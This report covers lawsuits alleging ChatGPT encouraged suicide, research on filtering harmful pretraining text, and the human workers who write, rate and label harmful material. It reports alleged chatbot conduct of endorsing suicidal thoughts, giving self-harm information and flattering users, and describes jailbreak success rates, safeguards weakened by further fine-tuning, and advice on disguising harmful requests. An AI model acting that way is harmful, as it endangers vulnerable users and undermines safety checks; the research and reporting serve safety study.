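The family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, left open whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal court allowed claims over the chatbot's design and an alleged failure to warn users to go forward, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits of those claims.

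In early 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate the Raine case with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. There were 12 cases according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), or 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Murphy paused the cases until the court system assigned a trial judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

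On 14 October 2026, lawyers filed four more private lawsuits in San Francisco and expected them to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples include ChatGPT promoting suicide or failing to discourage it.

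One of the new private cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

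## Should violent and sexual text be removed before training begins?

Present evidence supports removing only some violent and sexual text. Filtering web text can keep a model from learning specialised dangerous knowledge. But removing everything unpleasant doesn't reliably produce a chatbot that behaves well, and in some experiments it made the model easier to provoke into behaving badly.

Filtering the pretraining text is a separate choice from using harmful prompts in post-training. A developer can delete pornography from the web text and still teach the model later how to answer a sexual request. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining text, then trained a second copy of the model on safety data and merged what it had learned into the final version.

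### How much harmful text is on the web?

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-4o to sort three million web pages. One million came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, and one million each from C4 and FineWeb, cleaned-up collections that developers use for pretraining. The team called a page "toxic" if it promoted harm and "topical" if it discussed harm neutrally, as in a news report on a riot or a guide to recovering from an eating disorder.

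About 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages were toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl, 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. But pages that promoted self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting, made up 1.6% of FineWeb and 0.9% of Common Crawl. The filters behind C4 and FineWeb check for hateful and sexual words, so they could easily miss a page that encourages someone to starve.

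These figures are rough, especially for self-harm. When specialists checked GPT-4o's labels on 491 pages, only 59% of the pages it had flagged for promoting self-harm did so, and the test contained just 12 such pages.

Topical pages made up 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb, and were more common than toxic pages in both cleaned-up collections. A filter based on words such as "self-harm" can't distinguish between the two types, and may delete a medical article on suicide prevention along with a page that romanticises suicide. A developer who used such a filter would lose many of the pages that show how to discuss suicide responsibly.

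### Adding 4chan to the training data

Most developers assume that a model will behave better if its training data contains less abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this at Harvard by adding abusive text to it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4, which they treated as clean, and varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its offensive content. The proportion of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

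The team then gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two public tests and used an automated tool, Perspective API, to score the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. Models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output.

The result changed when the team tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering them. Steering finds a direction in a model's internal activity associated with toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. Among the steered models, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10%. At higher shares toxicity rose again, but it stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text.

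These are the scores on one of the tests, ToxiGen, where lower is better:

| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

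Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which the team measured as a rise in prediction loss. The clean model's loss was 2.60 before steering. Strong steering raised the loss to 2.88 for the clean model and 3.23 for the 4chan model, so the very low score of 2.6 came with much worse prediction.

With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, doing better on both measures than the clean model did with strong steering. On the second test, though, the strongly steered clean model was less toxic than the weakly steered 4chan model.

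The last two rows matter more for most chatbots, because developers rely heavily on fine-tuning and preference training. The 4chan text barely helped supervised fine-tuning but made direct preference optimisation considerably more effective.

The 4chan data also helped against automatically generated jailbreaks, but only when combined with steering. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model.

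### Why might reading abuse help?

Li and colleagues think a model forms a more distinct internal representation of a concept when it sees more examples of it. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them overlap. If a model has read few insults, it might represent them in nearly the same way as informal speech, and steering it away from insults would also make its writing stiff. If the two representations are further apart, a developer can suppress one with less damage to the other.

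The team first tested this idea on a tiny model with four internal dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. For each pattern, it calculated the overlap with every other pattern and kept the largest:

overlap of pattern i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other patterns j

Here vᵢ is the direction that represents pattern i, with a length of 1. An overlap of 0 means the pattern has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares a direction with another pattern. Patterns that the team made rare in the training data had a high overlap. As the team added more examples of these patterns, their overlap dropped sharply towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

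The team then looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B by training simple detectors to recognise toxic text from the model's internal activity. On average, the detectors were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more components with unusually accurate detectors, and steering acts only on the 30 components whose detectors are most accurate.

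This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. If a more distinct representation were all that mattered, it is hard to see why steering worked best at 10% rather than at 20% or 25%. The team also kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more 4chan text were trained on more text overall. This meant that a loss of clean text couldn't have harmed the results, but the extra training might account for part of the benefit.

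A bigger problem is that the Harvard models each read only 20 to 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano. If harmful text that filters missed made up just 1% of a collection that size, the model would still read 250 billion tokens of it, roughly ten times the total that any Harvard model read. A large model might therefore learn to represent toxicity well from what its filters miss. Li and colleagues themselves call 25% exaggerated and say developers should find the right share by experiment.

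The study also measured toxic language, most of it hateful, so it doesn't show whether training on graphic violence or pornography would make a chatbot better at handling those subjects, let alone at answering someone who is suicidal.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also rewrite a harmful page while keeping its subject. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a Llama model rewrite passages scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. For example, a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

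The team turned the worst passages, which scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned those conversations into short educational articles about the ethics of the subject. It also tried inserting a warning tag throughout harmful passages so that, when the finished model writes, the software can discard possible continuations that seem likely to lead to that tag.

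All the models then had the same post-training, which included safety examples. At that point they almost never complied with harmful requests, whatever they had read in pretraining. The differences appeared only after the team trained them further on school mathematics problems, which weakened the safeguards:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
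| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags added | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten text and the refusals made much more difference than the filter. By the paper's figures, the refusals reduced successful requests by 8.5 percentage points and moral education reduced them by 5.1, although the paper describes moral education as the largest gain.

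The tags had to be included from the start of training. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

The paper supports some exposure to harmful subjects, but gives weaker support for keeping harmful text unaltered. Its models improved with training on rewritten passages, refusals and lessons, whereas the Harvard models were trained on raw 4chan posts. The final version was trained on harmful passages, but with warnings attached. The filtered model scored only five percentage points worse than the unfiltered one in a test designed to wear down its safeguards.

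In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size and introduced the rewritten passages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models were trained on only safe text. Before any post-training, the models trained on only safe text throughout were the least safe, and those given the passages and refusals after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

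The best timing depended on how the team used the model. With the method that avoids the warning tag, introducing the material from the start worked better. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, although more data didn't consistently make the model safer.

Training only on safe text may also reduce a model's knowledge. The models trained on the rewritten material from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for those that never had it. Average scores across seven tests differed by only about one percentage point. All five authors had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so this usefully extends the earlier result but does not independently check it.

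### Dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing terms from a list, and one version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The stricter version removed about 8% of pretraining documents.

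The unfiltered model correctly answered 43% of multiple-choice questions about such threats, on a set chosen to exclude questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%, where random guessing would give 25%. On a harder version without answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general abilities weren't noticeably worse.

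The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, even when the team trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This matters most for open models, which anyone can download and retrain. But the filtered models could use dangerous information when the team put it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if a chatbot can look up the same facts online.

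These results seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensity, a tendency to behave in some way. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can keep a model from learning it by removing those documents. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up those tendencies from almost anywhere.

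To test this, they attacked a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* in several ways. It resisted harmful retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered model and was much more vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak. The results support their explanation, but they warn that the same may not hold for large models, since the ones tested had only 1.7 billion parameters.

If the distinction is right, a filter could help keep a chatbot from learning how to make an unusual weapon. It would do much less to stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal person. The praise and farewell that ChatGPT allegedly sent Zane Shamblin required no specialised knowledge. Information about common methods of suicide or violence falls awkwardly between these cases, because it is knowledge but appears in news reports, novels and medical texts as well as on dangerous websites.

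In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering keeps working as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages inside them.

Both methods worked better on larger models. Removing passages left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Deleting documents left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Removing passages also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

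The filtered models then learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This counts against the claim that a model must know a subject well before it can learn to refuse questions about it. The result is still consistent with the distinction between knowledge and propensity, because medicine is a body of knowledge. The experiment also shows that a careless filter could remove useful knowledge, since the filtered models answered common health questions correctly only about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

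None of these 2026 tests on text used a model as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter ones from 2025, and leading chatbots are probably far larger. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested image generators with up to 3.6 billion parameters. Filtering unsafe images out of the pretraining data had almost no effect on picture quality, but later fine-tuning on only safe images made every version produce unsafe pictures more often. Image generators and chatbots may behave differently, but this result is another reason to test a filtered model again after post-training.

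### What else do filters remove?

Filters meant to remove harmful text can also remove mentions of people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They matched names in the text to a database of real people and counted how many mentions each filter removed, grouping people by gender and by whether they had a Western or post-colonial background.

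| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mainly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
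| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters screen for harmful language. They generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same background, and the FastText classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. The last two filters select for good writing. They removed more mentions of men, but they were poor safety filters. The one based on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

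Part of the gap comes from pornography. Among Western women, the harmful-language filters removed pornographic actors most often, and a developer may be happy to lose those pages. The effect on the whole collection was also small. By these figures, the list of sexual words would reduce women's share of mentions from about 21.5% to about 21.2%. But the count covers only people in the database, so it misses private individuals and people whom a text describes without naming.

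Individual filters can also mistakenly flag text whose removal does nothing for safety. The phrases that the hate-speech list matched most often included "married to" and "slave", a word that any history of slavery would contain.

Outsiders can rarely check for these problems in a commercial chatbot. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open about their filters, and that recent reports often gave only a general description. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they knew the filter had worked.

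## Who writes, reads and labels the harmful material?

Most of the people who write, read and label harmful material for AI developers are contractors hired through other companies. Some write harmful prompts, and others rate answers, label text and images, or read what real users have typed. Clinicians and other experts also contribute, and OpenAI has a small team that reviews dangerous conversations.

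People who take jobs writing prompts about violence know what the work involves, but those hired to pick the better of two edited photographs may not expect sexual images. Pay ranges from about a cent a task to $55 an hour. There is no reliable public count of the people who do this work.

### Writing harmful prompts

To test how its chatbot handles violent or suicidal requests, a developer needs someone to write them. Anthropic hired crowdworkers to do this for its 2022 red-team experiment. Developers also use large data companies such as Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn. Scale offers work to freelancers through its subsidiary Outlier.

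In 2025, Business Insider obtained internal documents about Outlier projects in which freelancers wrote prompts in pairs, one harmful and one benign. A writer might pair a request for help stalking a former partner with a question about how to get a restraining order. Such pairs help limit over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines harmless requests.

The writers had to follow the project's definition of harm instead of their own. People often disagree about what is harmful, so if each writer had used their own standard, the model would have been trained on inconsistent examples.

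But a shared definition also requires writers to follow the client's policy even when it conflicts with their conscience. They may have to submit a prompt they find repellent as benign, or treat a request that seems reasonable as harmful.

The documents ruled out only one category of material, which left writers a very wide range of harm to cover. They also contained advice on disguising harmful requests. Disguised requests are useful for testing, since Karne found that safety classifiers missed indirect requests far more often than blunt ones. To write them, the writer has to imagine what a person with bad intentions wants and then find an innocent-sounding way to ask for it.

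One worker earned $55 an hour, far more than most data workers in the United States report.

Scale told AFP that it always warns workers in advance about sensitive topics and that they can stop a task at any time. But workers who have sued the company say it required them to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as suicide, poisoning and murder, without adequate safeguards. Scale declined to comment on the lawsuits.

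The two accounts are partly compatible. A worker may be free to leave a task but unable to afford to, especially if the pay depends on finishing. Whether workers have a real choice depends on whether Scale pays for unfinished tasks, offers other work at the same rate, and later makes fewer offers to people who often stop. In its reply to AFP, as Dawn published it, Scale did not address these points.

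### Rating answers and labelling text

A rater reads a chatbot's answers and scores them or chooses the best one. Developers can use these choices as ranked pairs to train a preference model. Much of the material is ordinary, so raters may see harmful material only occasionally, but they often have to judge it quickly.

Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes the newspaper's interviews with people who rate answers for Google through a contractor called GlobalLogic. One rater initially had 30 minutes for each task, but after six months the limit started to shrink, eventually reaching 15 minutes, in which she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. A rater with half as much time is more likely to miss a subtly harmful answer. Ten of Google's trainers, too few to represent the whole workforce, told the Guardian they had grown disillusioned,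 partly because they felt the product wasn't safe for users.

Raters also need rules about what counts as a good answer. Inc. magazine found safety guidelines from Surge AI, a data company whose subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, hires contractors to train models such as Claude. According to Futurism, the guidelines cover medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence, among other subjects.

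Many of the rules depend on small differences. For example, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it may tell a joke about gay people that does not insult or endanger them. It should not answer a direct question about how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how intruders get past security. The second distinction is hard to apply because a general explanation can answer much of the direct question.

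Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The company said it had made the examples provocative on purpose, because models must learn what dangerous material looks like to learn safety. If the document was only for research, it is weak evidence of the rules contractors followed when they worked on Claude. However, Surge last updated it in July 2024, after chatbots had become popular.

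Labelling differs from rating because the worker classifies material that already exists. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets to an outsourcing firm in Kenya to be labelled for a classifier that would detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Some described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. The main purpose of a labeller's job on a project like this is to classify the worst material, and the labels are useful only if someone reads it closely.

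Labelling images can require even closer attention. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has done this work since 2018, told AFP that labellers who prepare crime-scene pictures have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them. The pictures can help a model learn to write autopsy reports, which is a legitimate medical use, so labellers would still see this kind of material even if models were barred from giving harmful answers.

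Experts generally do narrower tasks for better pay. Dawn reports that Outlier has advertised for people with knowledge of biology, Malay or programming in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. As models improve, developers need more people who can spot a mistake that an ordinary rater would miss. Safety work also needs experts, such as the clinicians who wrote and rated ChatGPT's answers about suicide. An expert in chemistry or medicine can judge whether an answer contains a detail that makes it dangerous.

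### OpenAI's Project Lily

Some contractors read messages from real users, who may not know that another person will see them. 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026) reported, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people for this work under the name Project Lily.

A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The reviewer then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible answers from ChatGPT. According to the guides, a good answer is accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". The documents also show reviewers training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as a person.

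This work is used for training, and 404 Media distinguishes it from the safety reviews in which OpenAI looks for users who are planning to hurt others. The two overlap somewhat, because Project Lily's reviewers are instructed to escalate any task that raises a possible safety concern or contains personal information.

Reviewers on a project meant to improve ordinary answers will probably still read messages from people in distress. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about one message in every 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If OpenAI chose conversations at random and left such messages in, a reviewer who read 200 messages a day would see one about every ten working days. The true rate could be much lower if OpenAI removes these conversations first, or higher if it selects difficult ones.

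The dashboard does not show usernames, but it sometimes shows a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details before reviewers see them. The company acknowledges the filter can miss some of these details.

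*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models. It said this applies to users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats.

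### Microsoft's Copilot reviewers

Two weeks later, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that contractors were also reviewing prompts and pictures from users of Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. At least hundreds of people do this work, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his report, *Microsoft Copilot Users' Prompts and Uploaded Images Are Reviewed by Human Contractors* (2026).

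In a typical task, the contractor sees a user's request, the photograph the user uploaded and two versions edited by Copilot, and picks the better one. A good edit follows the request, leaves the rest of the picture alone and has no visible flaws. Contractors are also told to trust their first reaction.

Many of the requests are sexual. Contractors described requests to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and one reported a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of young girls. Others saw material that promoted anorexia. One contractor found a set of eight upskirt photographs and asked for a way to flag unsafe content in the task. A person who works on the project told 404 Media that faces are always visible and that many of the requests are "dubiously consensual".

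The contractors who reviewed Microsoft Copilot prompts had much less warning than people who sign up to write harmful ones. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*, also reports that explicit material reached them without notice. At least some of them came through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and AI projects. In its guidelines, Prolific tells researchers to take particular care with generative AI because they can't fully control what it will show people. Prolific did not respond to 404 Media.

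Microsoft said that it uses customer data "to improve our products and enforce our code of conduct", which covers both training and enforcement but is about customer data in general. Bot Mutiny says that these contractors judge the quality of edits and do not vet users' requests for offensive content.

This makes it hard to defend the Copilot work as safety training. If a user asks for a sexualised edit of a stranger's photograph and both versions comply, a contractor who follows the criteria will choose the more convincing edit. If Microsoft then trains on that choice, it rewards the model for making harmful edits well. Microsoft may remove such examples before training, but it did not say so in its statement.

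The contractors' complaints also show how a task's design can lose useful information. When reviewers can only choose which edit looks better, their answers don't record that they recognised a picture as abusive, which would help both to train a safety classifier and to enforce Microsoft's rules.

### The team that reads dangerous chats

Other staff work on enforcement, reading conversations that OpenAI's automated systems have flagged as possible plans for violence. OpenAI describes them as a small team with the authority to act against users, without saying whether the team's decisions later become training data.

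According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first concentrated on fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A woman called Sarah felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living.

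ChatGPT now has more than 900 million users. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If that rate still held for 900 million people, it would mean about 1.35 million people a week. A small team could read only a tiny fraction of their chats, so whether anyone sees a dangerous chat in time depends mostly on how well the automated systems select chats for review.

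These reviewers can't avoid harmful material as easily as the people on Project Lily. Lily reviewers can choose another task, and most of their prompts are probably harmless. The safety team reviews conversations that a system has flagged, and skipping one could leave a threat unread.

### What American data workers report

The best evidence on pay and conditions in the United States comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them, usually for about an hour.

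The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs included rating search results, writing content, evaluating chatbots and checking internet safety. The figures therefore cover data work in general, not only work with harmful material.

The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. The answers show that these problems exist at several of the largest suppliers. But people with complaints may have been more likely to see the questionnaire and answer it, so the percentages don't measure how common a problem is among all American data workers.

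The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. That comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22% had experienced homelessness because they couldn't afford housing. Here is how their pay compares with other reports:

| Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful prompts for Outlier, one worker | $55 an hour | Business Insider |
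| Expert tasks for Outlier | $30 to $50 an hour | Dawn |
| US data work, full-time employees | Median of $21 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| US data work, independent contractors | Median of $20.50 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| US data work, part-time employees | Median of $14.60 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Labelling from home in Colombia, one worker | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |
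| Labelling for Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary | About 1 cent a task | Dawn |

The hourly and per-task rates aren't directly comparable because tasks vary in length, and some of the one-cent Remotasks jobs can reportedly take hours. A single $55 rate also doesn't show that work with harmful material generally pays more. The rate might reflect the worker's skills or location, and people in quite different kinds of job can encounter similar material, as the Kenyan and Copilot projects show.

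Advertised rates can also overstate what people earn. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Workers who refuse an upsetting task may therefore go back to waiting without pay.

The survey also raises doubts about the quality of the data, because rushed or untrained workers make more mistakes when deciding whether an answer is harmful. Some companies give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the people who had one felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

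Many respondents still valued the job because they could work from home and set their own hours. This mattered especially to people with disabilities or family to care for, and about a third of respondents reported having a disability. Some workers told interviewers they wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. This suggests that not everyone does the work only because it was forced on them, though someone with few alternatives can value a job and still be unable to refuse its worst parts.

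GlobalLogic directly employs some of the people who work on Google's products and hires others through at least seven staffing firms, which offer different benefits. Some workers are employees, and others are independent contractors, who have fewer legal protections. The report gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, so the figure is approximate.

### How many people do this work?

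AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate that the companies behind the main AI models probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but say too little information is public to establish the number. Dawn refers to millions of people worldwide who supply data to AI models, but that figure covers a much broader range of work, including labelling pictures for self-driving cars. Neither figure shows how many people handle harmful material.

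The numbers for individual projects are also vague. 404 Media initially reported that hundreds of contractors worked on Project Lily. Bot Mutiny says 404 Media had reported thousands of OpenAI contractors, some of whom review real prompts. Both could be right if Lily is only one of several projects. There is no comparable figure for the writers on the Outlier projects, and OpenAI's safety team is described only as "small" and "tiny."

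Adding up the data companies' own lists of workers wouldn't give a reliable total, because one person can appear on several. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 cents a task, works for five platforms.

It is also unclear where most of these people live. Antonio Casilli, a French sociologist who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that most were in low-wage countries and generally between 18 and 30. They earned little for their level of education. But he studied data labelling as a whole, and the people who write harmful prompts may be a different group, since they need to know the slang and indirect phrases that speakers of a particular language would use.

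Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of exposure, because a Copilot reviewer who saw one abusive photograph in a month would count the same as someone who wrote about suicide every day. To compare them, researchers would need to know how many hours each person spent on harmful material, what it contained and whether they could refuse it.

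## How does the work affect the people who do it?

Some people who read harmful material for AI developers report nightmares, depression and broken marriages. Others say they enjoyed the work. Both accounts are believable, because the jobs differed in what people had to read, how long they did it and whether they could stop. There is no good estimate of how many people the work harms, since most of the evidence comes from interviews, legal claims and developers' own short surveys.

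### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best-documented case is the labelling project that OpenAI began in Kenya in November 2021 through Sama, a San Francisco contractor that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" firm. The main account, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023), draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who remained anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods.

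The labels were for a safety classifier that would check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and help remove harmful text from future training data. OpenAI confirmed that the classifier eventually became part of ChatGPT.

TIME found three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages they read ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and much of the text seemed to come from the web. OpenAI also prompted its own models to generate text resembling the worst content on the internet, to give the workers more varied examples, according to the journalist Karen Hao in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*.

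Some passages were hard to label. In one story, a character who had clearly not consented to sex later seemed to respond, and a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the story as sexual violence. The document TIME saw contains no reply.

Sama disputes much of what the workers say about their conditions:

| Subject | TIME's documents and interviews | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
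| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers repeatedly denied requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

A worker had about two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the sexual content, later said in the interview *The Human Cost of AI* that he could classify more than 700 texts a day. The length of the passages might explain some of the difference, since they grew from one or two sentences to five or six paragraphs. Even at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, someone working five days a week would read about 1,400 passages a month.

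OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of analysts and team leaders. The most junior labellers earned a basic $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit, so they stood to lose nearly 30% of that income if they moved to a less disturbing project.

OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. If the workers' accounts are right, OpenAI relied on protections that did not work.

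### What the workers say it did to them

All four people who spoke to TIME said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse and called the experience "torture."

Three others gave their names in *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT*, a 2023 podcast episode from The Wall Street Journal. Alex Kairu, who labelled violent text, had been outgoing but began to avoid people. He had nightmares about people cutting themselves and asked his brother to stay with him until he fell asleep.

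Okinyi had recently married when the project began and was devoted to his young stepdaughter. He began to keep his distance from her because she reminded him of what he had read. He also lost interest in intimacy with his wife, but hadn't told her about the texts because he didn't want to frighten her. She eventually left, telling him he was no longer the man she had married. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) reports that Okinyi also had insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and was still struggling more than a year after the project ended.

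Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that the counsellors asked how his day had been and what his plans were. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, also thought the counsellor was unqualified. In his later interview, Okinyi said that managers had given the workers no access to mental health support. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint that the sessions were poor.

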